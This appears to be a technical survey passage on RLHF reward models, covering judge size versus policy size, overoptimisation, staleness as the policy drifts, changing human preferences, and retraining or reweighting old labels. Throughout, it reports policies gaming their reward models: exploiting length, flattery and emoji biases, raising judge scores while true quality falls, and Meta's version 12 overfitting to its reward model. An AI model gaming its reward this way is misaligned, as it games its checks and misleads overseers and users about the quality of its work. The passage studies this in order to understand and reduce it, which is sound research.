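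Hou and colleagues tested policies with up to 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the nine-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the largest. The gains also shrank as the policy grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, as many as the largest policy, so the decline doesn't show that the smaller reward model was too small.

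A larger policy also has less room to improve. The nine-billion-parameter policy started with an average of about 32% on these tests, so if the gains are in percentage points, training eliminated about 6.5% of its errors. A gain of 1.9 points would eliminate the same share for a policy that started at about 71%. That would have been a very high score in 2024, so lack of room probably explains only part of the fall in gains. The remaining errors may also have been harder to correct, whatever the size of the reward model.

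Raychev and colleagues found the clearest sign that a policy can be too large for its judge, but only with a reasoning judge. They trained four policies against a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge for about 460 steps. The policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached their highest gold ratings near the end, while the four-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the eight-billion-parameter policy around step 130. With an answer-only judge of the same size, the largest policy was still improving at step 450.

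The two kinds of judge also gave opposite answers about whether to make the policy or the judge larger:

| Sizes | Elo with an answer-only judge | Elo with a reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 8 billion, judge 4 billion | 1645 | 1402 |
| Policy 4 billion, judge 8 billion | 1513 | 1488 |

Using the larger policy worked better with answer-only judges, even though it was twice the judge's size, but using the larger judge worked better with reasoning judges. A simple rule about the ratio of policy size to judge size can't explain both results.

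Raychev and colleagues also fitted a formula to all their results. For answer-only judges, doubling the policy's size was associated with a gain of 176 Elo points, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. The formula fits well, but it assumes that a larger judge helps small and large policies equally. Their experiments can't test that assumption, because every combination included either a four-billion-parameter policy or a four-billion-parameter judge. For example, they never paired the eight-billion-parameter policy with a 0.6- or 14-billion-parameter judge.

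Many other studies can't show whether a smaller reward model matters because they change the sizes of the reward model and the policy together. Ono and colleagues, for instance, trained policies of four sizes and always used a reward model the same size as the policy.

A policy can also be too small to benefit fully from training with a good reward model. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) uses a reward model that scores the reasoning in answers to medical questions. It compares training a policy on these scores with selecting the best of 16 answers from the untrained policy. For a four-billion-parameter policy, training averaged 0.734 across four datasets, against 0.685 for the best selection method. For a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, selection was slightly better, at 0.633 against 0.614. Selection can work if the policy sometimes writes a good answer, but training requires the policy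 to learn to reason better, which the smaller one apparently couldn't do as well.

The size of the reward model relative to the policy could still matter for very large policies. But so far, there is much stronger evidence that better reward models help than that reward models need to grow with the policy.

### When more accurate judges train worse policies

The way a judge learned can matter as much as its size. Raychev and colleagues found that the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did, at every size tested. Yet the answer-only judges trained policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons:

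| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the answer-only judge in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
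| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |

The average lead was 126 points, so the gold judge would prefer the answer-only judge's policy about 67% of the time. In three of the eight comparisons, the interval includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. The lead grows with the size of the policy in the first four rows, but has no clear trend with the size of the judge in the others.

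Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling by an average of 130 points from their peak to the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. One run in which the policy and the reasoning judge both had four billion parameters was a clear case of overoptimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose by 163 points while the policy's gold rating fell by 301.

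Training a reasoning judge for longer could make it less useful. One judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of pairs rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy.

Raychev and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which they did not test. The reasoning judges learned through GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts but didn't check the reasoning, so they may have learned arguments that lead to the right verdict on stories written by people but not on the policy's stories. The answer-only judges learned through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the training method.

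The gold judge may also be less reliable on the policies' stories than on human stories, where it agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It was an answer-only judge from the same family as the others, so part of the smaller answer-only judges' advantage may come from sharing its preferences.

To check, Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger Qwen model compare stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It chose the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%. The 95% interval runs from 42% to 63%, so the result is inconclusive. The policy trained with a four-billion-parameter answer-only judge won only 17 of 40 comparisons, although it had a clear lead according to the gold judge.

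The policy also received high gold ratings despite an obvious flaw. When the policy and the answer-only judge each had four billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy began with the same line. The gold judge compared two stories at a time, so it could not penalise repetition across stories.

These problems make it hard to conclude that reasoning is harmful in a judge. The experiment is better evidence that static accuracy can be misleading, as Malik et al. and Razin et al. had already found. The results on judge size rely on the same gold judge, so they warrant similar caution.

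### Whether judging is easier than generating

The main argument for small reward models is that judging a response is easier than writing one. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, takes much less skill than solving it. If the same is true of most requests, a fairly small reward model could be good enough for a much larger policy.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use a maze as one example of how a reward model can have less to learn than a policy. The reward model only has to recognise whether a route reaches the exit without going through a wall, while the policy has to learn the right direction at every point in the maze. Because the reward model's task is simpler, it may need less preference data. Reinforcement learning can then train the policy on the harder task of finding a route.

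This argument is about how much data a model needs, and it can hold even if the reward model and the policy are the same size. Swamy and colleagues note that developers commonly use reward models at least as complex as the policy. Whether a smaller network can do the judging is a separate question.

In one experiment, policies of several sizes summarised Reddit posts, and reward models of different sizes selected the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries nearly as good as those selected by a reward model of the policy's size. A much larger reward model did not noticeably improve the results.

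The result fits the argument, but noise in the summary preferences is another plausible explanation. When Stiennon and colleagues collected the original comparisons, even the researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. A small reward model might already predict such labels about as well as any model can, leaving a larger one little room to improve. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models did help in best-of-N sampling, but their gold model's labels had no such noise. They also tested a far wider range of sizes, going down to three million parameters.

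Selecting from a fixed policy's summaries is also an easier test of a reward model than reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. The policy needs to find only one kind of mistake that the reward model scores highly, such as the extra length that the smallest reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* rewarded. A small reward model can therefore be good enough for selecting responses but still fail in training.

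Raychev and colleagues found gains with judges larger than the policy but, as they point out, this doesn't refute the argument. Even if judging stories is easier than writing them, it may still be hard enough that a 14-billion-parameter judge does it better than a 4-billion-parameter one.

How much easier it is to judge a response than to write one also depends on the request. A reward model can check a summary using only the original post, and a Sudoku solution using only the puzzle and its rules. But to check an answer about who designed an obscure bridge, a reward model without a search tool needs to know the same fact as the policy. Judging is little or no easier than answering for requests like this, and they are where a small reward model is most likely to reward invented facts.

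Developers of small policies can avoid much of the risk by using a larger reward model. NVIDIA trained its final 8- and 14-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade models with the 72-billion-parameter reward model. A developer training the largest model available has no larger one to build a reward model from, so its reward model can at best match the policy in size. The experiments described here included no policy with more than 200 billion parameters.

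## Why does a reward model become less accurate as the policy changes?

A reward model normally stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains the policy, so its score for a given response does not change. Its accuracy can still fall, because accuracy is an average over the responses it scores, and training changes which responses the policy produces. This loss of accuracy is called staleness, a term that also covers accuracy lost because people's preferences have changed since they labelled the data.

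### How training moves the policy away from the labels

Most of the reward model's labels compare responses from the SFT model, but after enough batches of PPO, the policy produces responses that the SFT model would rarely produce. No labeller has judged anything like them, so the reward model has to extrapolate. This is an example of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

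Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length *L*, measured in hundreds of words, and equals (6*L* − *L*²)/4. Quality rises up to 300 words and then falls. The SFT model writes answers of 100 to 200 words, and the reward model can learn only a straight line. The line that best fits the labels rises by about 0.75 for every 100 words.

| Length of answer | True quality | Reward model's score |
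|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 200 words | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 300 words | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 400 words | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| 500 words | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| 600 words | 0.00 | 5.00 |

For answers between 100 and 200 words long, the reward model ranks every pair as most people would. Its extrapolation beyond 200 words is useful at first, because answers keep improving up to 300 words. Past 300 words, each extra word lowers the quality but still raises the score. Given one answer of 400 words and one of 500, the reward model predicts that 68% of people will prefer the longer one, but 68% actually prefer the shorter. Once all the policy's answers are at least 300 words long, the reward model ranks every pair wrongly, even though its parameters haven't changed.

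Accuracy can also fall when the policy writes nothing new and only gives some kinds of response more often. In the earlier example, the policy collapses onto the 5% of the SFT model's responses that flatter the user. If the reward model overrates each of these by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 but scores everything else perfectly, its average error rises from 0.011 on the SFT model's responses to 0.22 on the trained policy's, because the responses it overrates have gone from 5% of the total to all of it.

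Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how large this effect can be. The average error on the current policy's responses is at most *C* times the typical (root-mean-square) error on the data behind the reward model, where

$$C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{train}}\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{policy}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\right)^{2}\right]}$$

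The fraction compares how often a prompt and response occur together now with how often they did in the reward model's training data. If nothing has changed, *C* is 1. In the flattery example, the policy writes flattering responses 20 times as often as the SFT model did, so *C* is the square root of 0.05 × 20², or about 4.5. Multiplying *C* by the typical error on the original responses, 0.05, gives a limit of 0.22, which is exactly the error in the example. The KL divergence is only about 3, so a policy can multiply the error while staying fairly close to the SFT model.

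The formula is more useful for explaining staleness than for predicting it. As in the earlier example of the KL penalty, modest changes to each token's probability can make a 200-token response about e⁵⁰ times as likely, which makes *C* enormous. The limit then doesn't help, because an error on a scale from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1 anyway.

### Why more of the old labels may not help

A natural response is to collect more labels before training starts. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that even an unlimited supply of them may not be enough. (This is an earlier paper than the one on gradient regularisation, with the same first author.)

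Let θ_old be the reward model parameters that give the lowest average loss on the SFT model's responses, and θ_new the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the current policy's responses. By the definition of θ_new,

$$\text{loss}_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; \text{loss}_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{new}})$$

Collecting more labels on the SFT model's responses brings the reward model closer to θ_old, but updating the policy requires a reward model close to θ_new. The two are generally equal only before the policy changes. In the length example, the best straight line rises by 0.75 per 100 words for answers of 100 to 200 words, but falls by 0.75 per 100 words for answers of 400 to 500 words. A million more labels on short answers would only make the estimate of the first slope more precise. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the error also affects the direction in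 which PPO adjusts the policy, so RLHF may never reach the best policy however long it runs.

The argument assumes that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, whatever its parameters. Statisticians call this misspecification. If some set of parameters did represent them exactly, it would give the lowest loss on both the old and the new responses. Unlimited labels would lead the reward model to those parameters, provided that the SFT model could in principle write every response that the policy writes. Language models meet this condition because they give every possible response some probability, however small. The limit that Tang and colleagues prove also implies that there would be no error on the new responses, because zero error on the training data remains zero when multiplied by *C*.

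Suppose the reward model in the length example could also learn a curve of the right kind. With enough labels on answers of 100 to 200 words, it would correctly predict the bend at 300 words without training on any answer that long.

Developers have a limited number of labels, however, and finding that bend takes many of them. The straight line predicts that 59.3% of people prefer a 150-word answer to a 100-word one, while the true curve predicts 60.8%. Telling these apart with reasonable confidence takes about 4,300 comparisons of that one pair of lengths. Training a real reward model also means selecting one of many curves that fit the old data equally well. The model can therefore become less accurate as the policy changes, even if it is able to represent human preferences.

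Even a reward model with billions of parameters can be misspecified, because it gives each response a single score. Suppose most people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, which can happen when different people care about different qualities. No three scores can reproduce those preferences, and the best compromise depends on how often each pair comes up. When the policy changes, those frequencies change, and so do the best scores.

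Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the argument with a simple two-dimensional problem. The policy picks points on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface over that plane, and the reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units. They measured the reward model's accuracy on pairs of points from the current policy. Accuracy was high at first but dropped quickly as the policy changed, and the policy's true reward rose and then fell.

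Four hidden units are far too few to reproduce the surface, so misspecification was certain in this example. For a language model, it's hard to know how much of the lost accuracy comes from misspecification and how much from having too few labels. This matters because more labels on the old responses would help only with the shortage of labels. Ackermann and colleagues' remedy, which reweights the old labels to suit the current policy, is meant to address misspecification.

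### How staleness differs from errors present at the start

A reward model trained on other models' responses can be inaccurate on a policy's responses even before reinforcement learning begins. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, trained a reward model on responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama and Mistral models. They then had people compare pairs of responses from their own SFT model, and the reward model agreed with only 56% of the choices.

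The reward model seems to have relied heavily on length when the responses were unfamiliar. In Kutalev and Markoff's tests, when people preferred the shorter of two summaries, the reward model chose correctly on 59.4% of pairs from the kinds of models whose summaries it was trained on, but on only 33.7% of pairs from the new model. When people preferred the longer summary, accuracy fell less, from 78.1% to 71.7%. The reward model relied on length even though Kutalev and Markoff had balanced the training data so that the longer response won no more often than the shorter one.

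To separate staleness from initial error, a developer would have people compare pairs of responses from an early version of the policy and pairs from a later one, using the same prompts and instructions. Low reward model accuracy on the early pairs is an initial error, and any further drop on the later pairs could be staleness. The two are often connected. For example, a bias towards flattery may be there from the start, but it lowers accuracy more as training makes flattering responses common.

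Even a drop in accuracy measured this carefully can have a harmless cause. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt may become more alike and so harder to rank. Llama 2's reward models, for instance, were much less accurate when two responses were nearly tied than when one was clearly better. If training makes near ties more common, accuracy falls even though the reward model's mistakes are no worse than before.

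### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

Some of the best evidence from a working product comes from *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta developed the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. For each new version, it gathered recent conversations, asked annotators which of two replies was more engaging, and updated its reward models. The main reward model started from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

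Nie and colleagues tested successive reward models on batches of preference pairs from different months. For some pairs, annotators judged the latest reply in an existing conversation. For others, they chatted with a character themselves and judged each reply as it came. The table shows accuracy on three batches, first for a reward model whose data ended with the previous batch and then for one also trained on the new batch.

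| Batch | Existing conversations, before | Existing conversations, after | Live chats, before | Live chats, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

Before it was trained on a new batch, the latest reward model was only somewhat better than guessing on existing conversations and hardly better than guessing on live chats. Training on the batch raised its accuracy by 12 to 17 points, so the labels were fairly predictable, and disagreement between annotators can't explain the low accuracy before training.

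New data doesn't always bring such a large gain. In a separate experiment on pairs from user conversations, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0% where three annotators agreed on the label, but only from 59.0% to 60.2% on labels from a single annotator chosen at random. Noisy labels can therefore hide most of an improvement.

The September reward model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing within a month, and then its accuracy stayed roughly the same. It was right on 57.2% of the October pairs, 55.8% of the November pairs and 57.5% of the December pairs. A steadily changing policy should have made it less accurate every month, so perhaps each batch had peculiarities that a reward model could learn only from that batch.

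The December reward model, which had learned from three more batches than the September one, was also more accurate on the September batch (74.2% versus 72.5%). This suggests that annotators did not reverse their preferences during those months, since learning reversed labels should have made the reward model worse on the old ones, unless it could tell the batches apart. Nie and colleagues attribute the result to keeping their annotation guidelines mostly the same.

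These figures can't show how much of the loss came from changes in the policy, because too much else changed between batches. Users brought new prompts, and Meta had begun to add image generation. Annotators answered different questions as new problems appeared. Some of the replies they compared came from other models, or from a model asked to rewrite a reply. Tang and colleagues separate two of these causes by proving that *C* is at most the product of a factor for the change in prompts and a factor for the change in the policy. If the first factor is 2 and the second is 3, together they can multiply the reward model's error by up to 6. Estimating these factors would require comparisons that hold either the prompts or the policy fixed, but both changed between Meta's batches.

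In a chat product, a new policy changes the prompts as well as the replies, because the prompt for each reply includes the conversation so far, and the model wrote half of that conversation. The two changes are therefore also hard to separate, even in principle.

One of Meta's experiments suggests that newer prompts give better results. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version of the model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test with real users, the model trained on newer prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth, which is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Its engagement breadth, which reflects how regularly users engaged, was 1.6% higher. The experiment did not measure reward model accuracy, so it can't show whether the older prompts gave worse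 results because the scores were less accurate or because the policy got less relevant practice.

### The failure of version 12

Of the eight versions that Meta released after the product's public launch, all but version 12 raised engagement. On prompts from user conversations, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from Meta's internal testers, it did so only 43.7% of the time. Among real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth rose by only 0.05%.

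Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the policy to produce responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably, and that the policy had overfitted to the user conversations in the reward model's training data. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two kinds of prompts, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within that limit, and engagement improved again.

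Their explanation is plausible, but the numbers also fit others. The reward model may have had the same flaw from the beginning, and version 12 may have been the first policy to exploit it fully. Or the reward model may have predicted annotators' choices quite well, but those choices stopped matching what kept users talking. To distinguish between these explanations, Meta would need to compare annotators' judgments of version 12's replies with the reward model's scores.

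Version 12 also used far more emojis than most versions. Nie and colleagues link this to the drop in engagement and say they adjusted the annotation guidelines and the training data afterwards. However, emojis alone are unlikely to explain the failure, because their use had already jumped in version 11, which was one of the most successful versions, with an 18.2% increase in engagement depth.

### A judge that stayed calibrated during training

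A reward model can stay reliable while a policy trains against it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* warns that scores can become miscalibrated as the policy drifts, meaning that a stated probability no longer matches how often the response is right. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* and found a judge that stayed calibrated.

Agnihotri and Kapoor used a language model with 26 billion parameters as the judge. It reads a maths problem and an answer and gives the probability that the answer is correct. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze it. The probability was the reward for a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. Since the problems had known answers, they could check all 25,600 responses the policy wrote over 100 training steps, without using the results in training.

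The judge's expected calibration error was 0.074. This is the average gap between the judge's mean probability and the share of correct answers within groups of answers given similar probabilities. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for the whole run. If the policy had been learning to fool the judge, the reward would have risen above the accuracy.

The policy changed during this time, but not enormously. Its accuracy on a standard set of 500 maths problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, and its average response grew by 26%, from 837 to 1,056 tokens. A policy trained on the known answers changed in almost the same way, reaching 76.9% and 1,049 tokens, which suggests that the responses did not grow longer just to get higher scores from the judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor report no KL divergence, so it's hard to compare how far the policy moved with the changes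 in other experiments. An InstructGPT run used ten times as many responses as this one.

Other features of the experiment also made staleness less likely. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy. It only had to judge whether answers to maths problems were correct, which doesn't depend on how the policy writes them. An assistant's reward model has to judge many qualities, including tone and usefulness, and a change of style can change which response people prefer.

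Good calibration probably doesn't explain why the judge stayed steady. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a policy with a less well-calibrated judge built from the same language model. That judge's average reward was further from the policy's accuracy, at 0.09 to 0.13 below it, but didn't drift above it either. Both results come from a single training run, and a steady average could hide errors that grow in opposite directions and cancel out.

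Changing the prompts hurt the judge's calibration more than changing the policy did. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the original policy usually got wrong, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy did not learn to exploit this overconfidence, since the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10% throughout training. The judge had been calibrated on a mixture of easy and hard problems, and that calibration did not suit a set on which most answers were wrong. The same thing could have happened in Meta's batches, where the prompts changed every month.

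### When people's preferences change

A reward model can also go stale while the policy stays exactly the same. People's tastes change, or the developer decides that labellers should judge responses differently. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, describe this with a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which scores depend on the time *t*:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,t) - r(x,y_l,t)\big)$$

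The ordinary formula leaves out *t*, so it treats outdated labels as noise. Suppose 80% of people used to prefer a formal answer to a casual one, but only 30% do now. If half of the labels come from each period, the formal answer wins 55% of the comparisons. The reward model then scores the formal answer 0.2 points higher than the casual one, although 70% of people now prefer the casual answer. More labels in the same proportions would reduce the statistical uncertainty in the scores without correcting the ranking.

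Son and colleagues simulated changes in preferences by switching from one reward model to another when they labelled the data, so their experiments can't show how quickly real people's preferences change.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this by asking people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, rather than to compare chatbot answers. Participants saw details such as each patient's years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session.

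On average, people changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient, and less so when the choice involved several trade-offs. Some of these changes must be noise, since the same person could answer the same comparison differently within a single session. A reward model that perfectly learned each person's usual choice would still be wrong whenever they chose differently.

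To look for more lasting changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers from each session, then checked how often each person's models made the same predictions. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). The clearest sign of drift came from the 153 least consistent people. For three of the four sessions tested, models trained on their answers made more errors the further ahead they predicted. The increase was smaller for everyone else.

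Preferences seemed to drift within two weeks, but not by much for most people. The change could be larger over the months or years in which a developer may reuse its preference data. It could also be smaller for ordinary chatbot answers than for hard moral choices that most participants had probably never considered.

Even when a change is real, it is unclear whether a reward model should follow it. Many participants based their later decisions on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make the later answers better labels, or they may have become tired, which would make the earlier ones better. Keswani and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell which happened from the choices alone.

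New guidelines are easier to deal with than changes in users' tastes, because the developer knows when it introduced the guidelines and which labels came earlier. Changes in taste leave no such record, and the policy itself may cause them. For example, people may enjoy an occasional emoji, so a reward model trained when emojis were rare would learn to reward them. The policy would then use them constantly, and people would tire of them.

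## Can a reward model be kept up to date?

A developer can keep a reward model fairly accurate by having people label the current policy's responses and retraining on the new labels. This requires a steady supply of new human labels, so researchers have also tried methods that don't need them. One approach reweights the old labels to match what the policy writes now, and another has AI models revise the reward during training.

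| Approach | What it needs | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human labels | Annotators and a new reward model for each round | Errors on the policy's current responses, and labels that no longer match people's preferences | Mistakes that most labellers share |
| Reweighting old labels | The SFT model's probability for each labelled response | A reward model that fits old responses at the expense of new ones | Changed preferences, and responses unlike any in the old data |
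| Automatic updating | An AI model good enough to find flaws in the reward | Flaws that this AI model recognises | Changed preferences, and flaws that the AI models share |

### Retraining at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic was retraining its reward models regularly by 2022. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and blamed a shortage of labelled responses good enough to earn such scores. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, and added these comparisons to the old ones. Then they trained a new reward model and policy and repeated the process, which they called iterated online RLHF.

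Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so labels on one policy's responses would cover only a narrow range. To counter this, Bai and colleagues deployed several versions of the policy at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

They also ran a controlled comparison. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses from their earliest models. Another learned from the same number, split evenly between those models, best-of-N sampling and the RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture, so the newer responses were useful in themselves and not only because they added to the total. (The mixture included best-of-N responses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of labelling the policy's own.)

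Even after training on all the data, including the new labels, the reward model chose correctly on 74% of test pairs from the earliest models, but only 70% of those from best-of-N sampling and 67% of those from the RLHF policies. Bai and colleagues think this is because better responses are harder to tell apart.

New labels also help only if labellers answer the right question. When collecting data on harmlessness, Anthropic had crowdworkers try to provoke bad behaviour and pick the *more* harmful of two responses. The policy learned to refuse, and its refusals soon earned scores near the top of the range in the data. It had little chance to learn how to explain a refusal or talk someone out of a harmful plan, because the labels mostly showed what to avoid. More comparisons of the same kind would not have taught it these skills, so Anthropic hoped to have crowdworkers choose the best response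 instead.

Meta did something similar for Llama 2 in 2023. It collected human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF. Before each new version, it gathered comparisons of responses from the latest models, because it had seen that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly without them. For variety, the two responses in each pair came from different variants of the model. When Meta trained the third version only on responses from the second, the model became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems, so Meta then included the best responses from all the earlier versions.

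### What splitting training into rounds should gain

Gao and colleagues used their formula for overoptimisation to estimate what such retraining is worth. In a single run, a policy that moves a distance *d* from its starting point gains a gold reward of *d*(α − β log *d*). Suppose a developer splits the run into *k* rounds, each covering a distance of *d*/*k*, and trains a new reward model for each round. The total gain is then

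$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term is the benefit of splitting the distance into several rounds. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and a distance of 4, the gold reward in a single round peaks at 1.36 and then falls to 1.23. With four rounds, each covers a distance of 1 and gains 1 × (1 − 0.5 log 1) = 1, so the total is 4.

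| Rounds | Distance per round | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.61 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 5.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 15.04 |

The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model must be as good near its round's starting point as the original one was near the SFT model. That probably takes as many new labels each time as the original reward model needed, so four rounds could need four times as many labels as one. If the developer split the original number of labels across four rounds, each reward model would be worse and the gain would be smaller.

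It also assumes that the distances add up, which requires each round to continue from the previous round's policy and move it in much the same direction. If training on the second reward model undoes part of what the policy learned in the first round, the policy's final distance from the SFT model is less than the sum.

The last row of the table can't be right. No amount of retraining is likely to raise the average response by 15 standard deviations over the same distance. The formula gives this result because its slope approaches infinity near the starting point, where it was already known to be wrong, and every extra round puts more of the training in that region. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance, but they don't know what that distance is. The derivation is a good argument for using several rounds, but a developer can't use it to work out how many.

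Splitting also leaves α unchanged, so it wouldn't reduce the loss that Gao and colleagues attribute to random errors in the labels.

### Testing four rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining with a simulated labeller, a gold reward model with seven billion parameters. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained a much smaller reward model on these labels, then used it to train a policy with 410 million parameters. They varied the policy's starting point and how they combined labels from different rounds.

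Retraining the reward model helped a lot when the policy restarted from the SFT model in every round. In the first round, the policy's gold reward became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar divergences, no matter how the researchers combined the labels. Even a reward model trained only on the newest labels did much better than the first, although it had no more data.

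Pooling the labels from all the rounds worked best, perhaps partly because each round supplied only about 1,000 comparisons. Reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments needed about 2,000, and four rounds together supplied about 4,000. Pooling could matter less for a developer with a large dataset.

Pooling also requires a reward model that can fit the old and new labels together. In the earlier length example, suppose the model learns from equal numbers of short and long answers. If it can fit only a straight line between length and reward, its scores will not depend on length, but if it can fit a curve, it will use both sets to find the best length.

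The gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts roughly this pattern. In the worked example, the second round adds 1.39, the third 0.81 and the fourth 0.58. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each policy restarted from the SFT model and so covered the whole distance with one reward model, while the derivation assumes that each policy covers only part of it.

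Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous policy, as the derivation assumes, which performed worst. The policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to prolonged training making the policy's responses less varied, which left it less able to find better ones. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies brought steady improvement, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

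This doesn't refute the derivation, because the predicted gain comes from retraining the reward model before the policy goes far past the point where quality peaks. Each round here had 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty, and the first went far past that point. A developer who continues from the previous policy therefore has to know when to stop each round, which requires some measure of quality other than the reward model. Restarting repeats a lot of training, but a round that goes too far then does much less harm.

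The simulated labeller never got tired or changed its preferences, so the experiment can't show how well retraining keeps up with changes in people's preferences. It also provides little evidence about the best retraining schedule for a large model.

### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model without collecting any new labels. Each preference pair keeps its old label but counts for more or less in the loss, depending on how likely the current policy is to write those two responses. The multiplier is the importance weight:

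$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\;\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The weight *w* doesn't include the chance that a labeller prefers one response to the other, because that chance is the same whichever model wrote them. Multiplying each pair's loss by *w* makes the average loss on the old pairs equal, in expectation, to the average loss on pairs that the current policy would write. With enough labels, training then leads to the parameters that best fit the current policy's responses. Without the weights, training might never reach those parameters, however many labels were added.

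Reweighting can't add information that the old labels lack. In the earlier flattery example, the policy writes only the flattering 5% of the SFT model's responses, each 20 times as often as the SFT model does. A pair of flattering responses therefore gets a weight of 20 × 20 = 400, and every other pair gets a weight of 0. Out of 100,000 labelled pairs, only about 250 would have any weight.

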